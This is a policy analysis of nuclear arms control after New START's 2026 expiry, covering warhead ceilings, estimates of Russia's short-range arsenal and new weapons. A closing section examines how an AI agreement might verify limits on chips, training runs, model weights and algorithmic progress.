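Other proposals would set a single ceiling for all warheads and let each side choose its own mix. This avoids the argument over which weapons are short-range, but it would not necessarily reduce their number. Under a ceiling of 4,000, for example, Russia would have to cut about 400 of its roughly 4,400 warheads, and it could take them all from its stored long-range warheads. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration hoped to set one ceiling for the United States and Russia and a lower one for China.

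A single ceiling would also count the warheads that each side keeps in reserve. Washington has openly said it wants to keep the option of returning its reserve warheads to missiles and bombers. CSIS estimates that American land-based missiles could carry twice as many warheads as they do now. The day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" for use if the president orders it. Such a cap would make Washington weigh that reserve against its other weapons, and Moscow would have to do the same with its short-range arsenal.

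Analysts also disagree about whether Russia's advantage in short-range weapons matters enough to make concessions for a limit. Some fear that Russia could use this advantage to intimidate NATO members near its borders, especially if the United States reduces its strategic forces. Others reply that Russia could threaten those countries with dozens of weapons as easily as with hundreds, and that many of its short-range weapons are closer to China than to NATO.

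Countries sometimes agree to unequal cuts. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. In return, the treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory, and its total ban was easier to verify than a ceiling would have been. But an agreement covering all warheads would offer Russia less and be harder to verify.

Political disputes stopped the first three attempts before anyone had to negotiate inspections. The fourth failed over verification, but the dispute was about how much inspection Russia would accept, not what inspectors could do. Even if Russia had accepted the American terms in 2020, a lasting cap would still have required a bargain over American weapons in Europe and both countries' reserves.

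### Positions in 2026

In February 2026 the second Trump administration called for a new agreement covering China's growing arsenal and all Russian nuclear weapons, including types that New START did not limit. Yeaw described the problem as a grid of six boxes, with long-range and shorter-range weapons for each of the United States, Russia and China. New START covered only two of the boxes, the American and Russian long-range weapons.

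DiNanno said the United States wanted "verifiable" and "enforceable" arrangements, but he did not explain how anyone would verify a limit on stored or short-range warheads. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Rubio set out three principles: the talks must include more countries than the United States and Russia, the United States would not ignore violations, and it would negotiate from a position of strength. He recalled the "intricate, constant systems" that past treaties relied on to check compliance but did not propose a new one.

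Verification would be hardest with China, which, unlike Russia, has never exchanged data or inspections with the United States. Yeaw said Washington does not know whether China still has nuclear bombs for aircraft. China's disarmament ambassador answered that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage, and that Russia and the United States should make cuts first (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

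The United States has not been consistent about whether arms control must include China. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. In July, Rubio said that true arms control "has to be triparty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Washington also proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers take smaller steps, such as giving advance notice of missile launches and communicating better in a crisis, but the five had not agreed on them by May.

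The three presidents issued a declaration with four points, one of them about nuclear weapons, at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The declaration repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not mention verification, stockpiles or short-range weapons (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and said that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

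That morning Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to the Chinese buildup, and said this would be hard. The obstacle he described was the size of the American cut, not verification. Xi's published remarks repeated China's support for abolishing nuclear weapons but, as the Arms Control Association noticed, left out China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins talks. This could be a sign of flexibility or courtesy to a guest.

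The next day, Russia's Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to the Russian newspaper report *Рябков* (Kommersant, 2026). He said the summit might bring detailed discussion of the subject closer, but thought it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Lavrov had made a similar argument when Russia was considering New START.

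Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient" in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He noted that the five recognized nuclear powers have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He wants all five to hold their nuclear forces at today's size, especially their long-range missiles and bombers, and to promise not to load extra warheads onto them. Satellites could check the limit on missiles and bombers but not the promise about warheads.

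## What became of the weapons no treaty limited

The United States and Russia each gave up most of their warheads even as their negotiators failed to limit total stockpiles. The American cuts are on public record, but nobody outside Russia could observe the Russian ones. Estimates of Russia's short-range arsenal have therefore varied widely, and American officials have described increases that other evidence did not support.

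### How far the American stockpile fell

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads, occasionally publishes the size of the stockpile. The table's figures for 1967, 1989 and 2023 come from NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), the 2013 figure from the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014), and the 2021 figure from ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024).

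| Date | Warheads in the American stockpile | Change since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 (the peak) | 31,255 | |
| 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell | 22,217 | −29% |
| September 2013 | 4,804 | −78% |
| 2021 | 3,713 | −23% |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | +1% |

The US stockpile peaked five years before the first strategic treaty, and no treaty ever obliged the United States to destroy a warhead. The treaties still had some influence, because a country with fewer missiles needs fewer warheads for them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the stockpile's decline both to changes in American nuclear planning after the Cold War and to compliance with arms control agreements.

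The timing suggests that planning mattered more. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*, the vast majority of the cuts came under the two Presidents Bush, and reductions since 2008 have been slow. The elder Bush withdrew short-range weapons without a treaty, and the younger Bush signed a treaty with no verification provisions. Under New START, which had the most detailed counting rules for deployed warheads, the total stockpile fell by only 23 percent between 2013 and 2021. It even grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019. The Federation thinks a new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles may be the reason.

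The number of short-range weapons fell the most. NNSA says it has dropped by more than 90 percent since 1991 but, like Russia, doesn't give the starting number. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* estimates that about 200 B61 bombs remain, roughly 100 of them in Europe. That is well below the Congressional Research Service's 2021 figure of 500, so outsiders are unsure of the American number too.

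A warhead that leaves the stockpile is not necessarily destroyed. The United States dismantled only 69 retired warheads in the year to September 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States and Russia each still have more than 1,000 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. They estimate that 9,745 warheads were available for use worldwide in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. They think new warheads may soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled.

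### What Americans thought Russia had

Estimates of Russia's short-range arsenal in 1991 start at 15,000 weapons. Kristensen and colleagues have collected most of the later ones.

| Year | Whose estimate | Russian non-strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | US government telegram | 3,000 to "5,000 plus" |
| 2011 | Pentagon official, citing nongovernmental sources | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| 2018 | Pentagon review of nuclear policy | Up to 2,000 |
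| 2021 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | About 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 2022 | US State Department, including warheads awaiting dismantlement | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | 1,477 |
| March 2026 | US Strategic Command | Up to 2,000 |
| 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | About 1,794 |

The downward trend is probably real, since the State Department's range was lower in 2022 even though it included warheads awaiting dismantlement. But the estimates are not independent. The Pentagon official who gave 2,000 to 4,000 in 2011 was quoting nongovernmental analysts, and in 2026 the best-known nongovernmental analysts changed their figure to fit the military's. Kristensen and colleagues warn that governments and researchers can end up citing each other, which may inflate the numbers.

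The 2026 revision followed a statement by Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. He told Congress in March that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 for its long-range forces and up to 2,000 for theater use. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, this was the first time Strategic Command had disclosed its own estimate, and the first American government figure for Russia's total in more than thirty years.

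Kristensen and colleagues could check the long-range part. From satellite images, official statements and old treaty data, they counted about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and 810 in storage. The sum, 2,606, agrees with Correll. Their overall total was still too low, so they concluded that their short-range estimate was wrong. They read "approximately" and "up to" as signs that the true numbers were below 4,600 and 2,000, and settled on 1,794 short-range warheads and a total of 4,400. This raised their short-range estimate by 317, or 21 percent, without any evidence that Russia had built 317 more warheads.

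| Russian forces | Estimated non-strategic warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navy | 767 |
| Air force | 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defense | 307 |
| Ground forces | 232 |

These figures look more precise than they are. Kristensen and colleagues say they do not have high confidence in the total, and they are least confident in the count of defensive weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook also gives about 4,400 for the whole stockpile, but Kristensen and Korda wrote that chapter too, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

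Outside estimates can be very accurate when a government publishes numbers. When the United States announced that it had 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, the Federation's estimate was 3,708, about 1 percent off. The United States had declared its total several times before, so the Federation could check its method against those figures. No treaty required the declarations. If Russia made similar ones, its stockpile would be much less uncertain, even without inspections of its depots.

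### Planning for the larger number

In 2018 Trump administration officials said that Russia had increased its short-range arsenal over the previous decade, but according to Kristensen and colleagues it had shrunk by about a third. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted that Russia's total stockpile would probably "grow significantly over the next decade", mainly because of short-range weapons. Early in 2022 some American intelligence analysts were rumored to expect the short-range arsenal to grow substantially by 2030, perhaps to double.

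In a March 2026 report to Congress, the State Department said there were "as-yet no indications of a large-scale increase" in Russia's short-range warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2020 prediction has until 2030 to come true, and some increase could already have gone undetected. If Russia had gone from 1,200 of these warheads to 1,800, both numbers would fit the government's range of 1,000 to 2,000. But a doubling from near the top of that range would probably have been noticed by now, at least in new storage or in the work of the units that handle warheads.

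Kristensen and colleagues think these forecasts are biased. The 1,000-to-2,000 range reflects disagreement within the American intelligence community, and the military typically uses the higher number in its threat assessments. Growth in the number of launchers may also have encouraged the idea that the number of warheads was growing. Russia has about 13 brigades with Iskander missiles, and Russian officials have said that each will go from 12 launchers to 16. At two missiles per launcher, that would be 416 missiles ready to fire. Assuming one nuclear warhead per missile would give almost twice the 232 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues attribute to all of Russia's ground forces.

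It is harder to show that the high estimates changed what the United States built. The Trump administration justified its low-yield submarine warhead by what it said were Russian plans to use short-range weapons first, a claim about intentions that a more accurate count would not have settled. Russia would also have a large advantage over the roughly 200 American bombs with either 1,000 weapons or 2,000, so the American complaint about the imbalance and the case for new American weapons would be much the same.

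The official estimate also did not rise as predicted. The Pentagon used a figure of 2,000 in 2018, and Strategic Command's commander later forecast significant growth, but the command's upper figure in 2026 was still 2,000. So worst-case thinking shaped the forecasts and the public debate more than the estimate itself. It may matter more in future, because governments are publishing less. In 2021, for instance, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and announced that it would stop disclosing how many it had.

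### New weapons outside the limits

Russia's recent weapons look like good examples of a state responding to a limit by putting its effort into whatever the limit leaves out. In 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, the Poseidon, both meant to carry nuclear warheads over intercontinental distances. Under Secretary of State DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that New START constrained neither. Russia tested both in October 2025 and says the missile flew 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours.

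Neither the Burevestnik nor the Poseidon is likely to add many warheads soon. The Burevestnik failed nearly a dozen tests before that flight, and an attempt to recover one from the sea killed five scientists and two soldiers. Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably still several years from deployment. A suspected launch site north of Moscow has nine pads, but only four of its nine launcher garages were complete by March 2026. Russia plans three or four submarines for the Poseidon, each carrying up to six torpedoes, for a total of 18 to 24, compared with the 1,550 warheads New START let each side deploy.

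Russia also had reasons for building these weapons that have little to do with the treaty's gaps. Its officials worry that American missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons could one day leave Russia unable to retaliate. A low-flying cruise missile and a torpedo would both avoid defenses designed to stop ballistic missiles. Kadlec (2026), in Pentagon testimony to Congress, instead presented the new systems as a sign that Russia relies on nuclear forces to offset its conventional weakness. The Avangard glide vehicle, a third weapon from Putin's 2018 announcement, would have been an odd choice for getting around New START, because it rides on a long-range missile of the kind the treaty counted.

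Russia's bombers are a less noticed example. Its older Tu-95s carry six nuclear cruise missiles inside the aircraft. Russia is fitting modernized ones with pylons for eight more under the wings, so each will be able to carry 14. New START would have counted either version as one warhead. But Russia has also been using the bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, and the extra pylons help with that too.

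Russia's short-range arsenal, the biggest category the treaties left out, shrank over the life of New START, which suggests that Russia was not shifting its effort to these weapons. Russia has been replacing Soviet-era short-range weapons with newer types, but probably with fewer of them. These weapons offset stronger conventional forces and help Russia match the combined arsenals of the United States, Britain and France, according to Kristensen and colleagues. They make up about 40 percent of Russia's stockpile.

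The United States is now planning more short-range weapons too. On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, previewed a review of American nuclear forces that will recommend more "limited options" short of an all-out strategic exchange. Liang (2026) writes in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that this probably means more types of tactical weapon. The Navy already plans to have a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would authorize two more short-range weapons, one launched from aircraft and one from the ground. Officials have not said which new systems the Pentagon will ask for.

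DiNanno listed "new theater-ranged nuclear forces" among the steps that the end of New START made possible. But the United States could have built short-range nuclear weapons at any time under the treaty, and for most of that period chose not to. Donlevy (2026), who opposes the new weapons in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, says the main reason for them is China's nuclear buildup, which the Pentagon wants to be able to answer in a Pacific war. Correll argued in August that more short-range launchers would make an adversary less likely to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional conflict. Donlevy replies that they would make nuclear use more likely by encouraging leaders to think a nuclear war can be kept small.

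Russia's advantage probably contributed to the American change of mind, since the first Trump administration presented the naval cruise missile partly as a response to it. Russia kept a large arsenal that no treaty limited, and the United States, after two decades of little concern, began to want one too. That is different from a treaty leading countries to put more effort into the weapons it doesn't limit.

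### The case against New START

The Senate knew about the gap when it approved New START in 2010. Senator James Risch proposed an amendment saying that the disparity in short-range weapons could undermine stability. Opponents answered that New START would prepare the way for limits on those weapons. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, his March 2026 testimony to a committee that Risch now chairs, DiNanno said that this argument "did not hold up well". He was right that no limits followed. American and Russian officials discussed such limits at several meetings in 2020 but reached no agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

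DiNanno had told the Geneva conference a month earlier that leaving these weapons out was New START's "most glaring shortfall" and put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He also said that the treaty covered almost all of America's deployed nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's much larger stockpile. That compares America's deployed forces with Russia's whole stockpile. Measured against total stockpiles, the treaty covered about the same share of each side's warheads. Russia's last treaty declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, about 35 percent of a stockpile of 4,400. The United States had 1,419 in March 2023, or 38 percent of its 3,748.

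Most of the American warheads that New START did not count were long-range ones in reserve, while Russia had more short-range weapons than stored long-range ones. Loading reserve warheads onto submarine missiles can take months. Russia could move short-range weapons to its troops much faster, in a region where NATO countries are within reach. DiNanno's concern about this is reasonable, but it is about what the weapons are for and where they are. His comparison makes it look as if New START's numbers were lopsided.

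The gap alone cannot explain why the treaty's limits lapsed. It existed in 2010, when the Senate approved the treaty, and in 2021, when the Biden administration extended it. American estimates of Russia's short-range arsenal were higher in 2010 than they are now. The largest change since then has been in China, and DiNanno gave that more weight than the gap. He told the senators that "most critically" China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its own arsenal. He also noted that the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used.

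That legal obstacle did not apply to Putin's informal offer of September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year. Trump at first called it a "good idea", according to Liang. American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi around the day the treaty expired, and Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions. Asked about the understanding on 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). Yeaw had already described New START as a "bad deal".

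By then, Russia's refusal of inspections and data exchanges had weakened the treaty. The State Department reported in 2026 that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of 2025 and had likely exceeded it toward the end of the year, though not on a large scale. An American official who wanted to drop the limits could have cited this instead of the short-range weapons.

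Now that New START has expired, Russia can still have as many short-range weapons as it likes, and it is also free to load more warheads onto its long-range missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues think this could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February that facing "a rapid Russian upload campaign" and the Chinese buildup at once would harm American security. For now Russia says it is keeping to the old limits and will continue to as long as the United States does.

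DiNanno says the treaty's end may open the way to talks that include the short-range weapons. Trump said in May that he wanted a pact capping the total number of warheads that the United States, Russia and China each have, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Such a cap would cover every warhead New START left out. But six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that Washington and Moscow were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. The Shenzhen summit in November did not produce negotiations either.

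The end of New START will also make it harder to know what nuclear forces Russia has. Kristensen and colleagues used to estimate how many warheads were on each type of missile by working backward from the totals Russia declared under the treaty, but the last declaration is now more than four years old. Outside estimates of Russia's long-range forces have until now been the reliable part of the count. Kristensen and colleagues expect them to become less certain every year until Russia and the United States exchange data again.

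## Model weights and algorithms as items an AI agreement could not count

Nuclear negotiators counted missiles because they could not count warheads. Most proposals for an AI agreement use similar proxies, namely the specialized chips that run AI and the long computations, called training runs, that produce new models. Neither proxy covers the finished model file or the knowledge of how to make it.

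### Why proposals count chips and training runs

A model's weights start out as random numbers, and a training run adjusts them until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run in operations, each an addition or multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably used more than 10^26 operations. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieved in practice, a run of that size would take about 32,000 such chips 90 days.

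A project like that is expensive and uses as much electricity as a small city, so it shares some of the qualities that made silos a good proxy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the chips, whereas secret data centers may be hard to find, and several small ones could train a model together. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras so that none could leave unnoticed, and check that the declared work accounted for the hours the chips had run.

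Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks, much as the National Academies did for warheads. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state has accurately described its declared uses of computing power and that it has no undeclared ones. They consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. They also warn that even full compliance with a limit on operations might not reduce the danger that led governments to agree to it.

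### A file compared with a warhead

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Chinese developers are already building models of that size or larger, as Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Copying a one-terabyte file to another continent takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second.

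| | Warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A building the size of a house can hold hundreds | A pocket drive can hold a whole model |
| Making another one | Takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a specialized plant | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
| Detection from outside | Radiation, usually within meters | No emissions at all |
| Upkeep | Batteries and tritium need replacing | None, although newer models overtake old ones |
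| After a theft | The owner has one fewer | The owner still has the original |
| Proof of destruction | Inspectors can watch the dismantling and measure the material | Deleting one copy proves nothing about the others |
| What it needs to have an effect | A missile, aircraft or gun | Chips to run it |

Easy copying makes a ceiling on the number of copies almost meaningless. A limit of 1,000 warheads constrains a state because building another takes material and work, but a state with one copy of a model can make a hundred within hours. An agreement could only ban having a particular model at all. Such a ban would be more like the INF Treaty's ban on a class of missiles, under which a single sighting proved a violation. It would be harder to verify, though, because satellites had some chance of photographing a banned missile but cannot photograph a file.

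Training a model also leaves little physical evidence. Plutonium production leaves measurable evidence in a reactor's graphite, but when a training run ends, the chips are used for other work. The remaining evidence is mostly in the data center's records, which its operator can alter or erase.

Inspectors who did obtain the file could not tell from reading it what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers are studying what a network's internal parts do, but their methods do not produce evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive. Inspectors would have to test the model by running it, and a test can miss an ability that nobody thought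 to look for.

### Registering models and guarding the files

Inspectors could confirm a model's identity more easily than a warhead's. A developer could register a model by giving inspectors a digest of its weights, the same kind of short code that could commit a state to its list of warheads. Inspectors could later visit a data center, compute the digest of the model running there and check whether it matched, without anyone reading the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe doing this inside a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that inspectors can be certain the model they test is the one in use. The basic tool for this is ordinary cryptography, whereas engineers have spent decades trying to confirm a warhead's identity without revealing its design.

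A digest identifies an exact file, however, and changing a single weight produces a completely different digest. Developers adjust their models constantly, and each new version would need a new entry in the register. An inspector who found an unregistered digest could not tell from it whether the model was a slightly altered old one or a new and much more capable one. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a determined state. A register could also be accurate but leave out some models, as a declaration of warheads can leave out some warheads.

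For this reason they suggest using very strong security to keep the weights inside a data center that inspectors monitor closely. Limiting outgoing data makes this more practical, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. An answer of 1,000 words takes about 6,000 bytes, so a data center that sends out 10 million such answers a day sends 60 gigabytes. A thief who could disguise stolen weights as 1 percent of that traffic would need more than four years to get a terabyte out. At a billion answers a day, the thief would need only 17 days, so a limit on outgoing data protects the busiest services least.

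That arrangement works against a thief or a disloyal employee, but under an international agreement it would also have to work against the data center's host government. The government could order staff to carry a drive out, much as plant technicians tampered with samples while inspectors watched in the American test of 1967. It could also have made a copy before monitoring began that no later inspection would reveal. Monitoring would have to start before a model finished training to give much assurance about where its weights were. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the measures that governments would have to start developing early.

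Relying on whistleblowers requires less new technology than the other remedies. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside interviews with staff, intelligence gathering and devices in or around the chips. They propose that states protect people who report violations through narrow, non-public channels. They say how well this works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

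Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99^300). If five people know, it is about 5 percent. A secret training run on tens of thousands of chips would probably involve hundreds of engineers, technicians and suppliers, so there is a good chance that a whistleblower would expose it. One person can keep a forbidden copy of a finished model on a storage drive, so a whistleblower is much less likely to expose that.

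None of these remedies works for a model whose developer has already published its weights. Anyone can download them, and the developer cannot count or recall the copies. An agreement would have to accept that published models will remain available, as a halt to plutonium production would have accepted existing stocks. But a few governments hold most plutonium, while published weights are on private computers all over the world.

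### What China and the United States have tried to control

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, to its list of banned or restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between offering a service and transferring the technology behind it. When a company offers a service from its own servers, the weights can stay there.

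The draft does not cover published weights. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry (2026) said in an interview that the controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish a model in future would automatically get a license, more or less on filing the paperwork. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the country's leading developers, had registered and completed open releases, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary on the supposed "Chinese AI ban" from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

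The exemption is sensible, since no ministry can control a file that anyone may download. But publishing a model permanently puts it beyond the rules. The registration requirement lets the government see what companies are about to release and object to it. A foreign government would get no such notice. It also could not check what Chinese developers keep to themselves, and the draft does not limit that.

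On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an American developer, a letter saying it needed a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls both to models and to access to them. The letter named the models individually. A government can do this with a company under its own laws because the company has to disclose its models and faces punishment for disobeying. It has no such power over another country's laboratories.

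So far, the two governments have agreed with each other only on measures that require no counting. They have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI.

### Why better methods weaken a computing threshold

An algorithm here means a method for building or training a model. One such method has a model use only a fraction of its weights for each word it processes, which greatly reduces the number of operations. An algorithm is more like a bomb design than a bomb, because people can remember it, publish it or take it to a new employer, and they still know it after sharing it. Inspectors therefore cannot count the people who know an algorithm, and a government cannot prove that it no longer knows one.

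Arms control could work despite the spread of bomb designs because a design is useless without fissile material. Better designs use less plutonium, but all of them still need kilograms of it. Better AI methods have so far kept reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and computing power is what most proposals would limit.

The closest parallel in the strategic treaties is the missile with several warheads, which made the number of launchers an increasingly poor measure of the threat. Negotiators could adjust the counting rule in SALT II because each side could monitor the other's flight tests, but a new training method requires no test that anyone outside the laboratory could observe.

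If methods become more efficient by a factor *a* every year, a capability that first took T₀ operations takes

T₀ / a^t

operations after *t* years. With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A treaty that still set its limit at 10^26 would then allow a run nine times larger than the one it was written to prevent.

In a similar calculation by Scher and Thiergart, a run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024. The table shows the same calculation for a run of 10^26 operations, which occupies 32,000 chips for 90 days, assuming that the chips get no faster.

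| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chips for 90 days | Operations needed after four years | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 320 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 3 |

Chips usually come eight to a server, so 400 would fill 50 servers, which fit in one room. At that point, a rule aimed at activities with thousands of chips would no longer cover the capability it was meant to limit.

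### How fast the methods are improving

Recent estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between twofold and sixfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one's abilities with less training. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers had little data and call the method quite unreliable.

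Estimates differ partly because researchers measure progress against different baselines. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an outdated baseline can make recent progress look faster than it is, so the last two rows of the table may be too pessimistic. The argument does not depend on the higher figures, because even the cautious estimate of twofold a year would cut the number of chips needed by three-quarters in two years.

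Negotiators could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but they would have to guess the rate. To hold capability constant for three years, the limit would have to fall 8-fold if efficiency doubles each year and 216-fold if it improves sixfold each year. Lowering it too slowly permits the models the treaty was meant to stop, while lowering it too fast bans models that are harmless by the treaty's own standard. A lower threshold also brings more universities, hospitals and ordinary companies under inspection, making the agreement more expensive and intrusive.

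Yuyuan Tantian lists three of the numerical markers in the Chinese draft: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, and abilities among the world's ten best. The first two will become less reliable measures of ability as methods improve, but the ranking will stay current. The ministry has also promised to take outdated technologies off the list. A ranking suits export controls, which are meant to protect a lead. It would suit a safety agreement less well, since the eleventh-best model of 2028 may be more dangerous than the best of 2026, and a secret model would not appear in any ranking.

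### Whether a computing limit would slow the methods too

A limit on computing power would lose its effect more slowly if better methods also depended on large amounts of computing power. Researchers have to test ideas to learn whether they work, and some ideas help only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that if most gains come from ideas like these, limits on computing power would make improvements harder to discover and use, and the improvements would benefit big developers more than small ones.

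This would help an inspector, because a secret project would have to stay small. Suppose such a project got only enough of the benefit for its efficiency to grow 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. After four years, it would need about 3,800 chips, rather than 400, for a capability that once took 32,000. A cluster of 3,800 chips is much harder to assemble and hide than one of 400, particularly if inspectors are tracking sales.

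How strongly algorithmic progress depends on computing power is still unclear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects both forward with a fixed ratio between their growth rates. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, so a further 10,000-fold increase in computing power would come with about a 1,000-fold increase in efficiency. Efficiency would surely keep improving if computing power stopped growing, though the fixed ratio implies otherwise, because researchers would go on finding improvements with the chips they had. A treaty that capped only the size of single training runs would also leave developers free to buy more chips and use them for more experiments.

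The same work gives a reason to expect the opposite. It cites evidence that doubling the research effort on software has generally more than doubled its performance or efficiency. If AI systems take over much of that research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the work estimates a roughly even chance that progress would accelerate as a result. A limit on computing power would then have to cover the chips running those AI systems as well as large training runs.

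### Restricting research and publication

Better methods would undermine any limit on computing power, so some proposals would also restrict research. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American group where Scher works, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the size of training runs. It would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) or makes the caps harder to verify. Countries would enforce this through their own laws.

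Less sweeping restrictions would allow the research but limit who learns the results. China's draft would forbid the export of technology that lets AI write and mutate malicious software on its own, and would require a license for AI techniques that help find security flaws. The American letter to Anthropic barred its foreign employees from accessing two families of models unless the company obtained a license. Developers can also choose not to publish their results.

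Governments and scientists tried to keep knowledge about nuclear weapons secret. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their results on nuclear fission, but a group in Paris published anyway. American journals later withheld such papers. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that they had disappeared, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet one. After the war, American law made weapon designs secret from the moment anyone thought of them, even a private citizen. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

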